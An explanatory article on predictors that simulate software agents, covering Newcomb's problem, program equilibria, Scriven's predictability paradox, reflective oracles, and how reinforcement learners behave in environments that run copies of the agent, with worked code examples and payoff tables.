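# Predictors that simulate the agent, and the regress of agents that simulate their predictors

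## Predicting an agent by running a copy of it

In decision theory and game theory, a predictor forecasts what an agent will do and arranges the agent's situation according to the forecast. If the agent is software, the predictor can run a copy of it and see what the copy does, which is not possible with a human. But if the agent can also run programs, it may run the predictor, which runs the agent again, and so on, possibly without end. There are several ways to stop this regress, such as limiting its depth or adding a random chance of stopping, but they do not all reward the same behaviour.

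### Newcomb's problem

The usual starting point is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A participant faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The participant may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Before the choice, a predictor with a good record has examined the participant and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The participant knows all this except the forecast, and can no longer change what the boxes contain.

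| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers compare the entries within each column and see that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the forecast was. Their reasoning corresponds to causal decision theory, which values an act by what it causes. One-boxers look at the predictor's record, in which people who take one box mostly leave with $1,000,000 and people who take both mostly leave with $1,000. This corresponds to evidential decision theory, which values an act by what is probably true given that one performs it.

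The theories conflict even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Let R be the probability that the forecast is correct, whichever choice the participant makes. The expected payoff is 1,000,000 × R given one-boxing and 1,000,000 × (1 − R) + 1,000 given two-boxing, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when R exceeds 0.5005. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) derives this threshold in a slightly more general form, though Lewis would take both boxes however reliable the predictor was. Philosophers remain split. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 31% of respondents accepted or leaned towards one box, and about 39% favoured two.

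Most of this debate leaves the predictor's method open. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the method determines the right choice. He recommends taking both boxes if the predictor relies on statistics about people like the participant, but only one if it simulates the participant's thoughts in detail, because the participant then cannot rule out being the simulation whose choice determines whether the box is filled. The recommendation to take one box rests on contestable premises, including that a detailed simulation of a person is conscious and would care about the original's winnings.

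### The predictor as a short program

Critics of Newcomb's problem often complain that nobody explains how the predictor is so accurate. Lewis answered that, in principle, one could predict a person by making a replica, putting it in a replica of the person's predicament, and watching what it does. The replica could be flesh and blood or a pattern of bits in a computer. This is not yet possible for human beings. In his essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of the person. Neal adds that quantum physics forbids duplicating a physical state perfectly without disturbing it, and that nobody knows whether a coarser copy of a brain would choose as the original does.

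Software escapes both difficulties, since digital computers exist to store and duplicate exact states. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, turn to AI agents for this reason: the scenario can be specified down to the last detail. They use "agent" loosely, for any decision-making system that runs on a computer, from a Python script to a large language model. What such a system does depends on its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. To predict the agent, copy the policy, give the copy the observation that the agent is about to receive, read off the copy's action, and fill the box accordingly. A training environment modelled on Newcomb's problem could do this in a few lines:

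```
def predictor(policy, observation):
    copy = duplicate(policy)
    return copy(observation)

def newcomb(policy):
    observation = "clear box: $1,000; opaque box: closed"
    forecast = predictor(policy, observation)
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == "one-box" else 0
    action = policy(observation)
    if action == "one-box":
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

Suppose a policy always one-boxes. The environment writes the observation and calls the predictor. The predictor copies the policy, runs the copy on the observation, and gets back "one-box", so the environment puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The environment then calls the original policy with the same observation. The policy returns "one-box", and the run pays $1,000,000. If the policy always two-boxes, the same steps leave the opaque box empty, and the run pays $1,000. A deterministic policy can reach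 only these two outcomes, because the copy and the original perform the same computation on the same input.

The match depends on that input. Neal points out that a digital participant is perfectly predictable if its surroundings are digital too, whereas a live video feed from outside would let the copy and the original see different things. (He regards the digital case as a separate problem from the standard one, and leaves open whether an AI should choose as a human should.)

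Randomness in the policy can also affect whether the copy and the original agree. Suppose the policy one-boxes with probability p. If the predictor also duplicates the state of the random number generator, the copy and the original draw the same number and always agree. If each makes its own draw, all four entries in the table can occur, and the two agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is one half when p is one half. Some versions of the puzzle leave the opaque box empty for anyone the predictor expects to choose at random, but the program above has no such rule.

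### Running a policy, reading it, and extrapolating from its past

A predictor could instead work out a policy's action from its source code or its weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network), without running it. Inspection can in principle establish what a policy does across many observations at once, whereas a run shows only what it does for one. For large networks, inspection is mostly infeasible. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that an environment with full access to an agent's source code may still be unable to extract the exact probabilities of its actions, but can always estimate them by sampling. Sampling introduces some error. For a policy that one-boxes half the time, a hundred independent runs give an estimate with a standard error of five percentage points.

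Extrapolation needs no access to the agent's policy. The predictor collects records of how this agent, or similar agents, chose before and assumes the pattern will hold. In Neal's example, a town's inhabitants descend from Norwegians and Italians, and a predictor somehow uses church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores to reach an accuracy of 0.8. Predictions from such records can be wrong when the situation is new, or when further training has changed the policy since the last record. Running a fresh copy avoids both problems, because the copy has the agent's current policy and is placed in the situation the agent is about to face.

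### A second example: programs that play for their owners

Newcomb's problem has one agent and one predictor, but in many situations each side would like to predict the other. The simplest is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld describes a version in which each of two players either takes 1 for itself or gives 3 to the other, and each cares only about its own total. If both give, each ends with 3, and if both take, each ends with 1. If only one takes, the taker ends with 4 and the giver with 0. Taking earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so the textbook prediction is that both take, although both would prefer that both gave. Game theorists call giving "cooperation" and taking "defection".

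Lewis argued that each player here faces Newcomb's problem. The 1 is the clear box, and the 3 is the opaque box, which is full only if the other player gives. If the other player is similar enough, they serve as a replica whose move forecasts one's own. The one-boxer's reasoning favours giving when the chance that the two players match exceeds two thirds. This threshold is higher than the 0.5005 in the original problem because 1 is a large fraction of 3. The two-boxer can still reply that cooperating with one's twin is, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is good news about the twin's move but does not cause it.

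In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the source code of the other programs, and possibly some random numbers, then outputs a move for its player. One player's choice of program can therefore affect the moves that the other players' programs make. The moves determine the payoffs as in the original game. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

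A program can use its opponent's code by reading it or by running it. One program that reads the code cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3 and neither gains by switching. But a single extra space in one copy makes both programs defect. Other programs search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, which works despite such trivial differences. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, object that proving anything about an opaque program, such as a large neural network, may be difficult or impossible. Running the opponent's program requires no understanding of how it works, and opponents that behave alike are treated alike.

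The obvious program of this kind runs its opponent and returns the same move. A program that always gives earns 3 against it, and one that always takes earns 1. So an owner who knows the other side has submitted the copying program does better by submitting the one that always gives.

### When the copying method halts

A program halts if it finishes after a finite number of steps. The Newcomb environment above halts whenever the policy does, because it calls the policy only twice, once as a copy and once as the original, and does little other computation. If the policy needs a million operations for one answer, the whole run needs about two million. A single pass through a neural network always halts because it takes a fixed number of operations. A language model that writes out its reasoning first is also guaranteed to halt if the length of its text is capped.

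The guarantee rests on the policy's never calling the predictor. Adding one such call removes it:

```
def policy(observation):
    forecast = predictor(policy, observation)
    return forecast
```

The predictor has to run a copy of this policy to produce the forecast, and the copy begins by calling the predictor. This regress occurs whatever the policy does with the forecast. It also occurs in the program game when both players submit the program that runs its opponent, though that program halts against an opponent that gives or takes unconditionally.

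The definition of a program game has to cover programs that never halt. Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome undefined when the submitted programs fail to halt against each other, and later restrict the programs so that no player can use a failure to halt for strategic advantage. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), also by Oesterheld, either assumes that every program halts or treats a failure to halt as a default move, such as defection.

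### What pays, and what training finds

Each way of restoring the guarantee raises two questions about incentives: which policy earns the most, counting its effect on the forecast, and which policy a given learning algorithm moves towards. The two policies can differ even in the plain Newcomb environment, which has no loop.

Suppose again that the policy one-boxes with probability p and that the copy makes its own random draw. The opaque box is full with probability p, and the agent collects the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − p. The expected payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or 1,000 + 999,000p. This increases with p, so the policy with the highest expected payoff always one-boxes.

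Suppose an algorithm records the average reward after each action and shifts the policy towards the action with the higher average. At any given p, runs that end in one-boxing average $1,000,000p, and runs that end in two-boxing average $1,000,000p + $1,000. Since two-boxing always has the higher average, the algorithm lowers p, which reduces both averages. Bell and colleagues describe this using ratifiable policies, whose actions are still the best available when the predictor expects that very policy. In their version of the problem, the optimal policy always one-boxes, but the only policy that is ratifiable in the strict sense always two-boxes.

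The gap depends on the copy making its own random draw. If the predictor also duplicates the random state, every run that ends in one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and every run that ends in two-boxing pays $1,000, so the same algorithm raises p. Bell and colleagues similarly point out that the more common version of the problem, in which the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, reduces to an ordinary decision process. Reward then depends on the action taken and not on the policy behind it.

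## How mutual simulation breaks down

If a policy in the Newcomb environment calls the predictor before choosing, the environment's first request for a forecast starts an endless chain of simulated copies of the policy, each waiting for the next. No copy reaches its choice of box, so no call returns. The environment never fills the opaque box, and the original policy never runs.

Three features of the programs together guarantee this. Each program calls the other before answering, whatever else it has observed. Each call passes on the same input. Neither program has a stopping case, meaning a condition under which it answers without making a call. A policy that called the predictor only when the clear box held more than $1,000 would finish, because the clear box never holds more than that in this environment. If each call passed on a counter one lower than the last, the programs could stop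 at zero. But changing the input is not enough by itself, since a counter can also increase forever.

On a real computer, every unfinished call takes up memory, so the run ends when memory or time runs out. The outcome then depends on a rule outside both programs. Filan recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament whose rules disqualified any program that ran too long. A training environment might discard a run that crashed, or score it as zero.

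The predictor could also detect the loop by keeping a list of unfinished calls and stopping when one repeats. It would still have to return a forecast, though, and there may be no correct one.

### Policies with no correct forecast, and policies with two

A deterministic policy that acts on a forecast is a rule that assigns an action to each possible forecast. With two forecasts and two actions, there are four such rules.

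| Policy | Action if the forecast is one box | Action if the forecast is two boxes | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Always two-boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Copies the forecast | One box | Two boxes | Both |
| Does the opposite | Two boxes | One box | Neither |

The environment can find the correct forecasts without any regress. Instead of letting the policy call the predictor, it writes a candidate forecast into the observation and checks whether the policy acts accordingly:

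```
def correct_forecasts(policy):
    matches = []
    for forecast in ["one-box", "two-box"]:
        observation = "the forecast is " + forecast
        if policy(observation) == forecast:
            matches.append(forecast)
    return matches
```

This function runs the policy twice and halts whenever the policy does. For a contrarian policy, which does the opposite of the forecast, the function returns an empty list. Whatever forecast the environment then uses will be wrong. If the environment defaults to "one-box", the contrarian takes both boxes and collects $1,001,000, the highest possible payoff. If it defaults to "two-box", the contrarian takes only one box, which is empty, and gets nothing.

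If the policy copies the forecast, the function returns both candidates. Either forecast would come true, so a predictor that optimizes only for accuracy has no basis for choosing between them, even though the agent receives $1,000,000 if the forecast is one-boxing and $1,000 if it is two-boxing.

Endless computation and the lack of a correct forecast are separate problems, but they are easy to confuse because the obvious contrarian program, which calls the predictor and returns the opposite, has both. A policy that calls the predictor, ignores the result and takes one box never finishes, although exactly one forecast of it is correct. A contrarian that receives the forecast in its observation always finishes, but no forecast of it is correct. Cutting off the nested simulations can therefore make the predictor return a forecast without making that forecast correct.

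### Scriven's avoider

Philosophers argued about the contrarian case in the 1960s, mostly about humans. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a person whose overriding wish is to falsify any prediction of their choice. If this person knows the predictor's data and can do the same calculation before they must choose, they can work out the prediction without being told it and then do something else.

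In his proof, Scriven supposes that the predictor's data imply a true prediction of what the person will choose. The person draws the same conclusion from the same data and picks a different option, so the prediction is false. The data must therefore imply either a false prediction or none.

Replicating the prediction also works better than choosing at random, which still leaves the predictor a 1/n chance of being right when there are n options. If surprising the predictor is worth u, replication gains an average of u/n more than a random choice, or u/2 with two options. Scriven added that the motive to surprise the predictor is easy to program, so the argument also applies to computers.

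The predictor can't solve the problem by working out its prediction and then reversing it, because the avoider replicates whatever the predictor finally settles on, after any number of reversals. Another response is that a third party watching both could predict the outcome. On this point, Scriven conceded that the number of predictors an avoider can falsify is at most one less than the number of options it has. In Newcomb's problem the limit is one predictor, because if two predictors make opposite forecasts, one of them has to be right.

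### The reply from Lewis and Richardson

The argument assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson called this assumption the Compatibility Premise and found no reason to accept it. The amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does, and there may be no pair of amounts that is enough for both.

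If a predictor and an avoider predict only by running each other to completion, they cannot both finish. Suppose both did, with the predictor taking P steps and the avoider taking A. The predictor's run contains a complete run of the avoider plus at least one further step, so P ≥ A + 1. The avoider's run also contains a complete run of the predictor plus at least one further step, so A ≥ P + 1. Together these give P ≥ P + 2, which no finite number satisfies.

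Lewis and Richardson thought an ambiguity made the premise tempting. For any given avoider, some possible predictor could do enough calculation to finish, and for any given predictor, some possible avoider could do the same. It does not follow that there could be a predictor and an avoider who both finish against each other. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction and cannot defy it. If the predictor does not finish, it can only guess.

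For software, the outcome therefore depends on computing budgets. A predictor with a large budget can simulate an avoider with a small one until the avoider gives up and chooses in some other way. Decision theorists also discuss the reverse case, where the agent has the larger budget, as in LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*.

Scriven might try to rescue the argument with an avoider that has no limit on its calculation and postpones its choice until it has finished. Lewis and Richardson answered that if the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the premise that both can finish would be true. If the premise is false, neither ever stops. The avoider would then need to be capable of endless calculation, which is more than having an arbitrarily high limit, and Lewis and Richardson denied that this is possible even in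 principle.

### When the avoider simply sees the forecast

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, objected that the timing reply misses a simpler version of the problem. In this version, the predictor must write its forecast on a slip of paper at a fixed time and show it to the avoider, who acts later. The avoider no longer has to calculate anything and can be a device that outputs 1 when it reads 0, and 0 when it reads 1. More speed or better data cannot help the predictor, because a correct forecast P would have to satisfy P = not-P.

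Lewis and Richardson's reply still works, but only if the avoider has to compute the forecast itself. If the environment writes the forecast into the observation, for example, the avoider can read it there instead.

Rummens and Cuypers also thought Scriven drew the wrong conclusion. In a deterministic world the full data do imply what the avoider will do. Suppose the predictor predicts two-boxing by default whenever it finds no correct answer. An observer whose forecast never reaches the avoider can work out that the predictor will write "two-box" and that the avoider will therefore take one box. The predictor could work this out too, but it cannot write "one-box" on the slip without making that prediction false.

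Rummens and Cuypers explained the difference by counting equations. The initial state of the world already fixes both the predictor's forecast P and the action A. Requiring P = A adds a third equation for two unknowns, so the system may have no solution. The outside observer's forecast is a third unknown, so it can always take the value that matches A. Under the copying policy, the condition becomes P = P and every forecast succeeds. They regarded this as an exceptional case where prediction works, since they were not asking which correct forecast the predictor should make.

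Philosophers call the puzzle the paradox of predictability, and they disagree about what it shows. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, asks why a perfect predictor inside the universe cannot coexist with a device that defies it. He considers three explanations, which are that the predictor cannot know the exact state of the world, cannot compute what follows from the laws of nature, or cannot know the laws. He defends the third, because he takes laws to be patterns in everything that ever happens, including what the device will do. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, thinks the puzzle has no such implications, because the predictor has simply been told to interfere with the system it is predicting in a way that makes its prediction false. This simpler explanation seems sufficient for a predictor that has an exact copy of a policy and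 the rules of its environment.

The two also differ on the comparison with the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Dorst points out that Turing's proof has the same structure, since it takes a supposed general test and builds a program that does the opposite of what the test predicts for it. Syrakos replies that halting concerns an unlimited stretch of time, whereas the device acts at a known moment. Both proofs use a program that does the opposite of what is predicted, but such a program can defeat its predictor even when every program involved halts.

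### Randomised forecasts

Scriven did not think probabilities would help the predictor. If the predictor concludes that the avoider will pick from some set of options r per cent of the time, the avoider can do so 100 − r per cent of the time instead. But this strategy fails when r is 50, because the two numbers are then equal.

To see how this works in Newcomb's problem, let the predictor answer "one-box" with probability q and "two-box" otherwise. Let a be the probability that the policy one-boxes after the answer "one-box", and b the probability that it one-boxes after "two-box". Overall, the policy one-boxes with probability aq + b(1 − q). The forecast is consistent if this equals q:

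q = aq + b(1 − q), which gives q = b / (1 − a + b).

For a contrarian, a is 0 and b is 1, so q is one half. The predicted and actual frequencies of one-boxing match only at 50 per cent. If the predictor said "one-box" 70 per cent of the time, for example, the contrarian would one-box only 30 per cent of the time.

The forecast now gives the correct frequency, but it need not be correct on each occasion. If the environment and the policy call the predictor separately, they receive independent answers. All four entries in the payoff table are equally likely, so the contrarian averages $500,500 and the individual forecast is right half the time. If both receive the same random answer, every individual forecast is wrong, although 50 per cent is still the right frequency.

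For a policy that copies the forecast, a is 1 and b is 0, so the formula gives 0/0 and every q from 0 to 1 is consistent. Randomising increases the number of correct forecasts from two to infinitely many, with average payoffs ranging from $1,000 to $1,000,000.

The solution for the contrarian also depends on hiding q. A policy given the exact value of q could one-box if q is at most one half and two-box if it is higher. No value of q would then be consistent, because the policy's probability of one-boxing would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and so never equal to q. Scriven made a similar point about elections, in response to the economist Herbert Simon, who had shown that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct percentage even though voters react to it. Scriven objected that this result fails if the voters' reaction jumps at 50 per cent, where the predicted winner changes.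 A policy given only a random answer cannot react this way, because its probability of one-boxing changes smoothly with q.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, showed that randomised answers can be consistent for all programs at once. An oracle, in computer science, is a device that programs can query but that need not itself be a program. Theirs takes a program and a fraction p, and answers whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than p. The program may query the same oracle, including about itself. For programs that halt with probability one and return 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

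- It always answers yes if the probability is above p.
- It always answers no if the probability is below p.
- It may answer at random, with any odds, if the probability is exactly p.

Suppose a contrarian agent asks a reflective oracle whether the agent one-boxes with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the agent one-boxes with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes, and the agent would never one-box. If 1 − x were below one half, the oracle would always answer no, and the agent would always one-box. Both cases are contradictions, so x is one half. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must answer this query yes or no with equal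 probability.

The proof that such an oracle exists starts with an assignment of probabilities to all possible queries and programs. Under the rules, any assignment requires certain answers, and these yield new assignments. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment is among those it yields. The theorem applies only because the oracle may answer with any odds when the probability is exactly p. Otherwise, the required answer would jump from no to yes at that point.

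Fallenstein and colleagues then define agents that ask the oracle which of two actions has the higher expected payoff. When these agents play one another, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Two ordinary programs that each simulated the other to decide would loop forever, but agents with the oracle each play heads half the time.

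These agents follow causal decision theory, so they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The oracle correctly predicts this, and the agent leaves with $1,000. An agent that always took one box would earn $1,000,000 with the same oracle.

### Why nobody can run the oracle, and what it leaves open

No randomised program that is certain to finish can give the oracle's answers. If one did, a contrarian could examine the program's possible random draws, estimate to within ten percentage points how often it would answer yes about the contrarian, and act on the estimate. If the estimate is below 50 per cent, the contrarian one-boxes for certain, so the program should always answer yes, but it does so less than 60 per cent of the time. If the estimate is 50 per cent or more, the contrarian two-boxes for certain, so the program should never answer yes, but it does so at least 40 per cent of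 the time. The oracle avoids this contradiction because programs can query it but cannot inspect how it produces its answers. Even a device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs could not replace the oracle, because it could not in general predict programs that use the device.

Wyeth and colleagues describe reflective oracles that are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of approximations that converge on the oracle's answer probabilities. But the program can't determine how close any approximation is, so an environment that needs a forecast by a deadline can't rely on it.

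Fallenstein and colleagues can construct an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers for a limited set of programs, provided the programs ask only about one another and make a bounded number of queries. Existing algorithms can find these equilibria. The equation for q above is a similar calculation for one policy and one call.

Neither result determines which consistent answer to use. For example, a copying policy queries the oracle about whether the policy itself one-boxes with probability greater than one half, then does what the oracle answers. The oracle can consistently answer yes every time, no every time, or yes half the time, with average payoffs of $1,000,000, $1,000 and $500,500 respectively. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs has a reflective oracle that produces it. Choosing the oracle therefore means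 choosing the equilibrium, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not specify which one to choose.

### Which learned systems can enter the regress

A single pass through a neural network cannot simulate a predictor that runs a copy of that network. The pass has a fixed number of operations, and the predictor needs at least that many plus its own overhead. If the forecast appears in the network's observation, there can still be no correct forecast, or two.

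A language model that reasons at length could try to work through the predictor's computation in text, which includes a simulation of the model itself. If its reasoning has a length cap, the model would reach the cap before reproducing a full run of itself under the same cap. In practice, it would more likely reason about what the predictor will conclude, which doesn't start a nested simulation.

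The regress can happen in practice when an agent can run code and has access to both the predictor and its own policy, perhaps through an interface that serves the same model. Each copy needs to write only a few lines to start the next, so capping the text each copy writes does not limit the total. Only a limit shared by all the nested runs, such as a common time budget, can do that. With several opponents, the number of runs can also multiply at every level.

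Some of these conditions are already common. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that it is normal to have many copies of one model, and suggests that organisations might publish the code of the systems that act for them so that others can read or run it. But a trained agent that samples its text at random may not call the predictor every time, and the regress ends if one copy in the chain answers without calling it. An unconditional regress seems more likely in hand-written code around a model, such as a wrapper that always queries the predictor before the model chooses.

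## Training against an environment that simulates the agent

The simplest way to prevent the regress is to let only the environment simulate. It can run the policy, but the policy receives only observations and rewards, so each simulation ends as soon as the policy returns an action. A developer can arrange this by not giving the agent access to the environment's code. Standard learning algorithms assume that an environment reacts only to what the agent actually does, but this one also reacts to what the agent would do, so it is less obvious what the policy will learn.

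### Extended environments

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the arrangement a formal definition. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it, and an ordinary environment in this field is a function of the history so far. Let x stand for a percept, which is an observation together with a reward, and let y stand for an action. The environment μ computes the next percept:

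xₙ₊₁ = μ(x₁y₁ … xₙyₙ)

An extended environment takes the agent π as an additional input:

xₙ₊₁ = μ(π, x₁y₁ … xₙyₙ)

In both cases, the agent is a function that maps a history to an action, yₙ = π(x₁y₁ … xₙ), and does not take μ as an input. Developers can therefore put any standard agent into an extended environment without modifying the agent.

The environment can depend on what the agent would do after any history, even one that could never happen. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 at the start if the agent would take action A after a history in which it had just taken B, and 0 otherwise. One agent always takes A, and another takes A except after that history, where it takes B again. Neither agent ever takes B first, so the history never arises and the two behave identically in every ordinary environment. But the extended environment gives the first agent 1 and the second 0. The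 decision processes that Bell and colleagues study are narrower because, as Alexander and colleagues describe them, they depend only on what the agent would do if its most recent observation were different.

Running a fresh copy through the whole history at every step would be slow, especially if the agent learns as it goes. In their code library, Alexander and colleagues give the environment a template for creating untrained copies of the agent. The environment instead keeps one copy and trains it alongside the real agent, one step at a time. It can also train the copy on a different history. One of their environments rewards an agent for acting as it would have acted if every past reward had been zero, so the environment trains the copy on the same observations and actions with the rewards set to zero. Some environments are impractical to run this way. If the reward depends on what the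 agent would do with its history reversed, each new step goes at the beginning of the reversed history, so the copy has to start its training again at every step.

This method requires the copy to behave as the real agent would. Alexander and colleagues call a type of agent semi-deterministic if, within a single run of a program, any two copies that the program creates and trains identically act identically. Agents that choose at random can meet this condition by reading from a shared, read-only list of random numbers generated in advance. Agents that read and write a common file may violate it, because simulating one of them can change what another does.

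Alexander and Pedersen propose using such environments to train computer-controlled characters in games. The environment penalizes a character for acting differently from how it would act if a certain player were invisible. The character learns to ignore that player unless reacting is worth the penalty, as it might be for a guard whose treasure the player is about to steal.

### The Tempting Button

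One environment in the library shows how badly standard training can go. On each turn, a button appears with a probability of 25 per cent. If there is a button, the agent earns 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for not pushing it. If there is no button, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment asks the copy what it would do if there were a button, and the agent loses 1 if the copy would push and earns 1 if it would not. A simplified version looks like this:

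```
class TemptingButton:
    def __init__(self, Agent):
        self.copy = Agent()       # a second, untrained agent

    def step(self, observation, action):
        if observation == "button":
            reward = 1 if action == "push" else -1
        else:
            answer = self.copy.act("button")
            reward = -1 if answer == "push" else 1
        new = next_observation()  # "button" 25% of the time
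        self.copy.train(observation, action, reward, new)
        return reward, new
```

If the policy pushes a button with probability b, its average reward per turn is 0.25(2b − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2b), which simplifies to 0.5 − b. Always pushing earns −0.5 per turn and never pushing earns +0.5. But on any turn with a button, pushing it earns 2 more than not pushing it and has no later consequences. The penalties for having a policy that pushes come on turns without a button, when the agent's actions have no effect.

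Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation, and DQN replaces the table with a neural network. A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The last column below gives each agent's average rate of pushing implied by the formula, assuming the agent and its copy pushed equally often.

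| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 99.8% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than a policy that pushes half the time, which would score 0. PPO's higher score is weak evidence that it had begun to discover the rule, because an algorithm that was merely slower to learn to push would also score higher over a fixed number of steps.

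This is an early result with small agents that had no description of the rules, and Alexander and colleagues consider their example environments far too simplistic to be good benchmarks. They also tested a "reality check", which makes an agent freeze and repeat its first action whenever its history contains an action it would not have taken. The check never changes what the real agent does, but it makes many of the simulated copies trivial to predict. It significantly improved the scores of DQN and PPO in two harder environments, each of which combined a pole-balancing task with a test of what the agent would do in other circumstances. It would not help with the button, because the imagined history there differs from the real one only in the latest observation and so contains no action that the agent would not have taken.

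### The term that a policy gradient leaves out

The cause of the failure is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the policy π one-boxes with probability p. The simulated action f, which serves as the forecast, and the real action a are independent draws from π. Expected reward is again 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which has a slope of +999,000. Raising p fills the opaque box more often, which contributes +1,000,000 to the slope, and gives up the clear box more often, which contributes −1,000. A learner that credits only the real action treats the forecast as fixed and finds a slope of −1,000.

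Policy-gradient algorithms, such as A2C and PPO, estimate the slope from samples. In the basic version, the learner multiplies the reward of each run by the gradient of the log probability of the action taken, with respect to the policy's parameters θ:

standard estimate = R(f, a) × ∇ log π(a)

Normally, this is correct. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the environment affects which runs occur, but its rules do not contain θ, so its terms drop out of the derivative. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the same justification as an assumption, namely that only the policy depends on the parameters and everything else is constant. An environment that runs the policy breaks this assumption. The probability of a run is now π(f) × π(a), and both factors depend on θ. The estimate needs a second term:

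complete estimate = R(f, a) × (∇ log π(a) + ∇ log π(f))

To check this with numbers, let p itself be the parameter and set it to one half. The gradient of the log probability is then +2 for one-boxing and −2 for two-boxing, and the four combinations of forecast and action are equally likely.

| Forecast | Action | Reward | Term for the real action | Term for the simulated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
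| One box | One box | 1,000,000 | +2,000,000 | +2,000,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | 1,001,000 | −2,002,000 | +2,002,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | 1,000 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Average | | 500,500 | −1,000 | +1,000,000 |

Individual estimates for the real action are around two million in either direction, so an average of −1,000 is very hard to detect. Bringing the standard error down to 1,000 would take roughly two million runs, and a short training run would mostly drift at random. Practitioners reduce such noise by subtracting a baseline, the reward they expected, before multiplying. If the baseline accounts for whether the opaque box was full, the noise disappears in this example, and all four cases give exactly −1,000. Better information about the box therefore makes the learner move more reliably away from the policy with the highest reward.

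Using a single draw as both forecast and action removes the problem, as does duplicating the random state. The probability of a run is then π(a), so the standard estimate is complete and averages 1,000,000 − 1,000 = +999,000. Every policy still earns the same average payoff as with independent draws, so a developer who measured only the average payoffs of fixed policies could not tell which way training would go.

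Sharing the draw does not help with the Tempting Button. The true slope with respect to b is −1, but a learner that credits only real actions estimates +0.5, because it counts only the turns with a button. On turns without a button, the copy answers a question the real agent does not face, so no real action can share its draw. The developer would have to record the copy's answer and add the missing term.

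Another option is to evaluate whole policies, for example by making a small change to the policy, running many episodes, and keeping the change if the average reward rises. This captures every effect of the policy, including its effect on forecasts, but usually needs far more runs. Research on performative reinforcement learning studies environments whose behaviour shifts with the policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to find the policy that is best after accounting for this shift. Its analysis includes an error term that is zero whenever the environment does not depend on the policy.

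### Where value-based learners can settle

Q-learning and DQN estimate the value of each action and mostly choose the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that any policy such a learner settles on is ratifiable in the strict sense, at least in the situations it continues to encounter, if two conditions hold. The learner must eventually choose only actions whose estimated values are the highest or very nearly so. And if its policy settles, its estimates must converge to the true values of the actions under that policy.

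In Newcomb's problem, the theorem implies that the only policy a learner can settle on is to always two-box. A learner that had settled on one-boxing but still tried two-boxing now and then would eventually find that two-boxing averaged $1,000 more, and would switch.

The result requires the learner to keep trying every action. If it stops trying one, its estimate for that action can stay wrong forever, and Bell and colleagues can prove only that the actions the policy still takes are all equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action trivially satisfies this weaker property. A learner that stopped two-boxing early, perhaps after some unlucky samples, could continue one-boxing and earn $1,000,000 each time.

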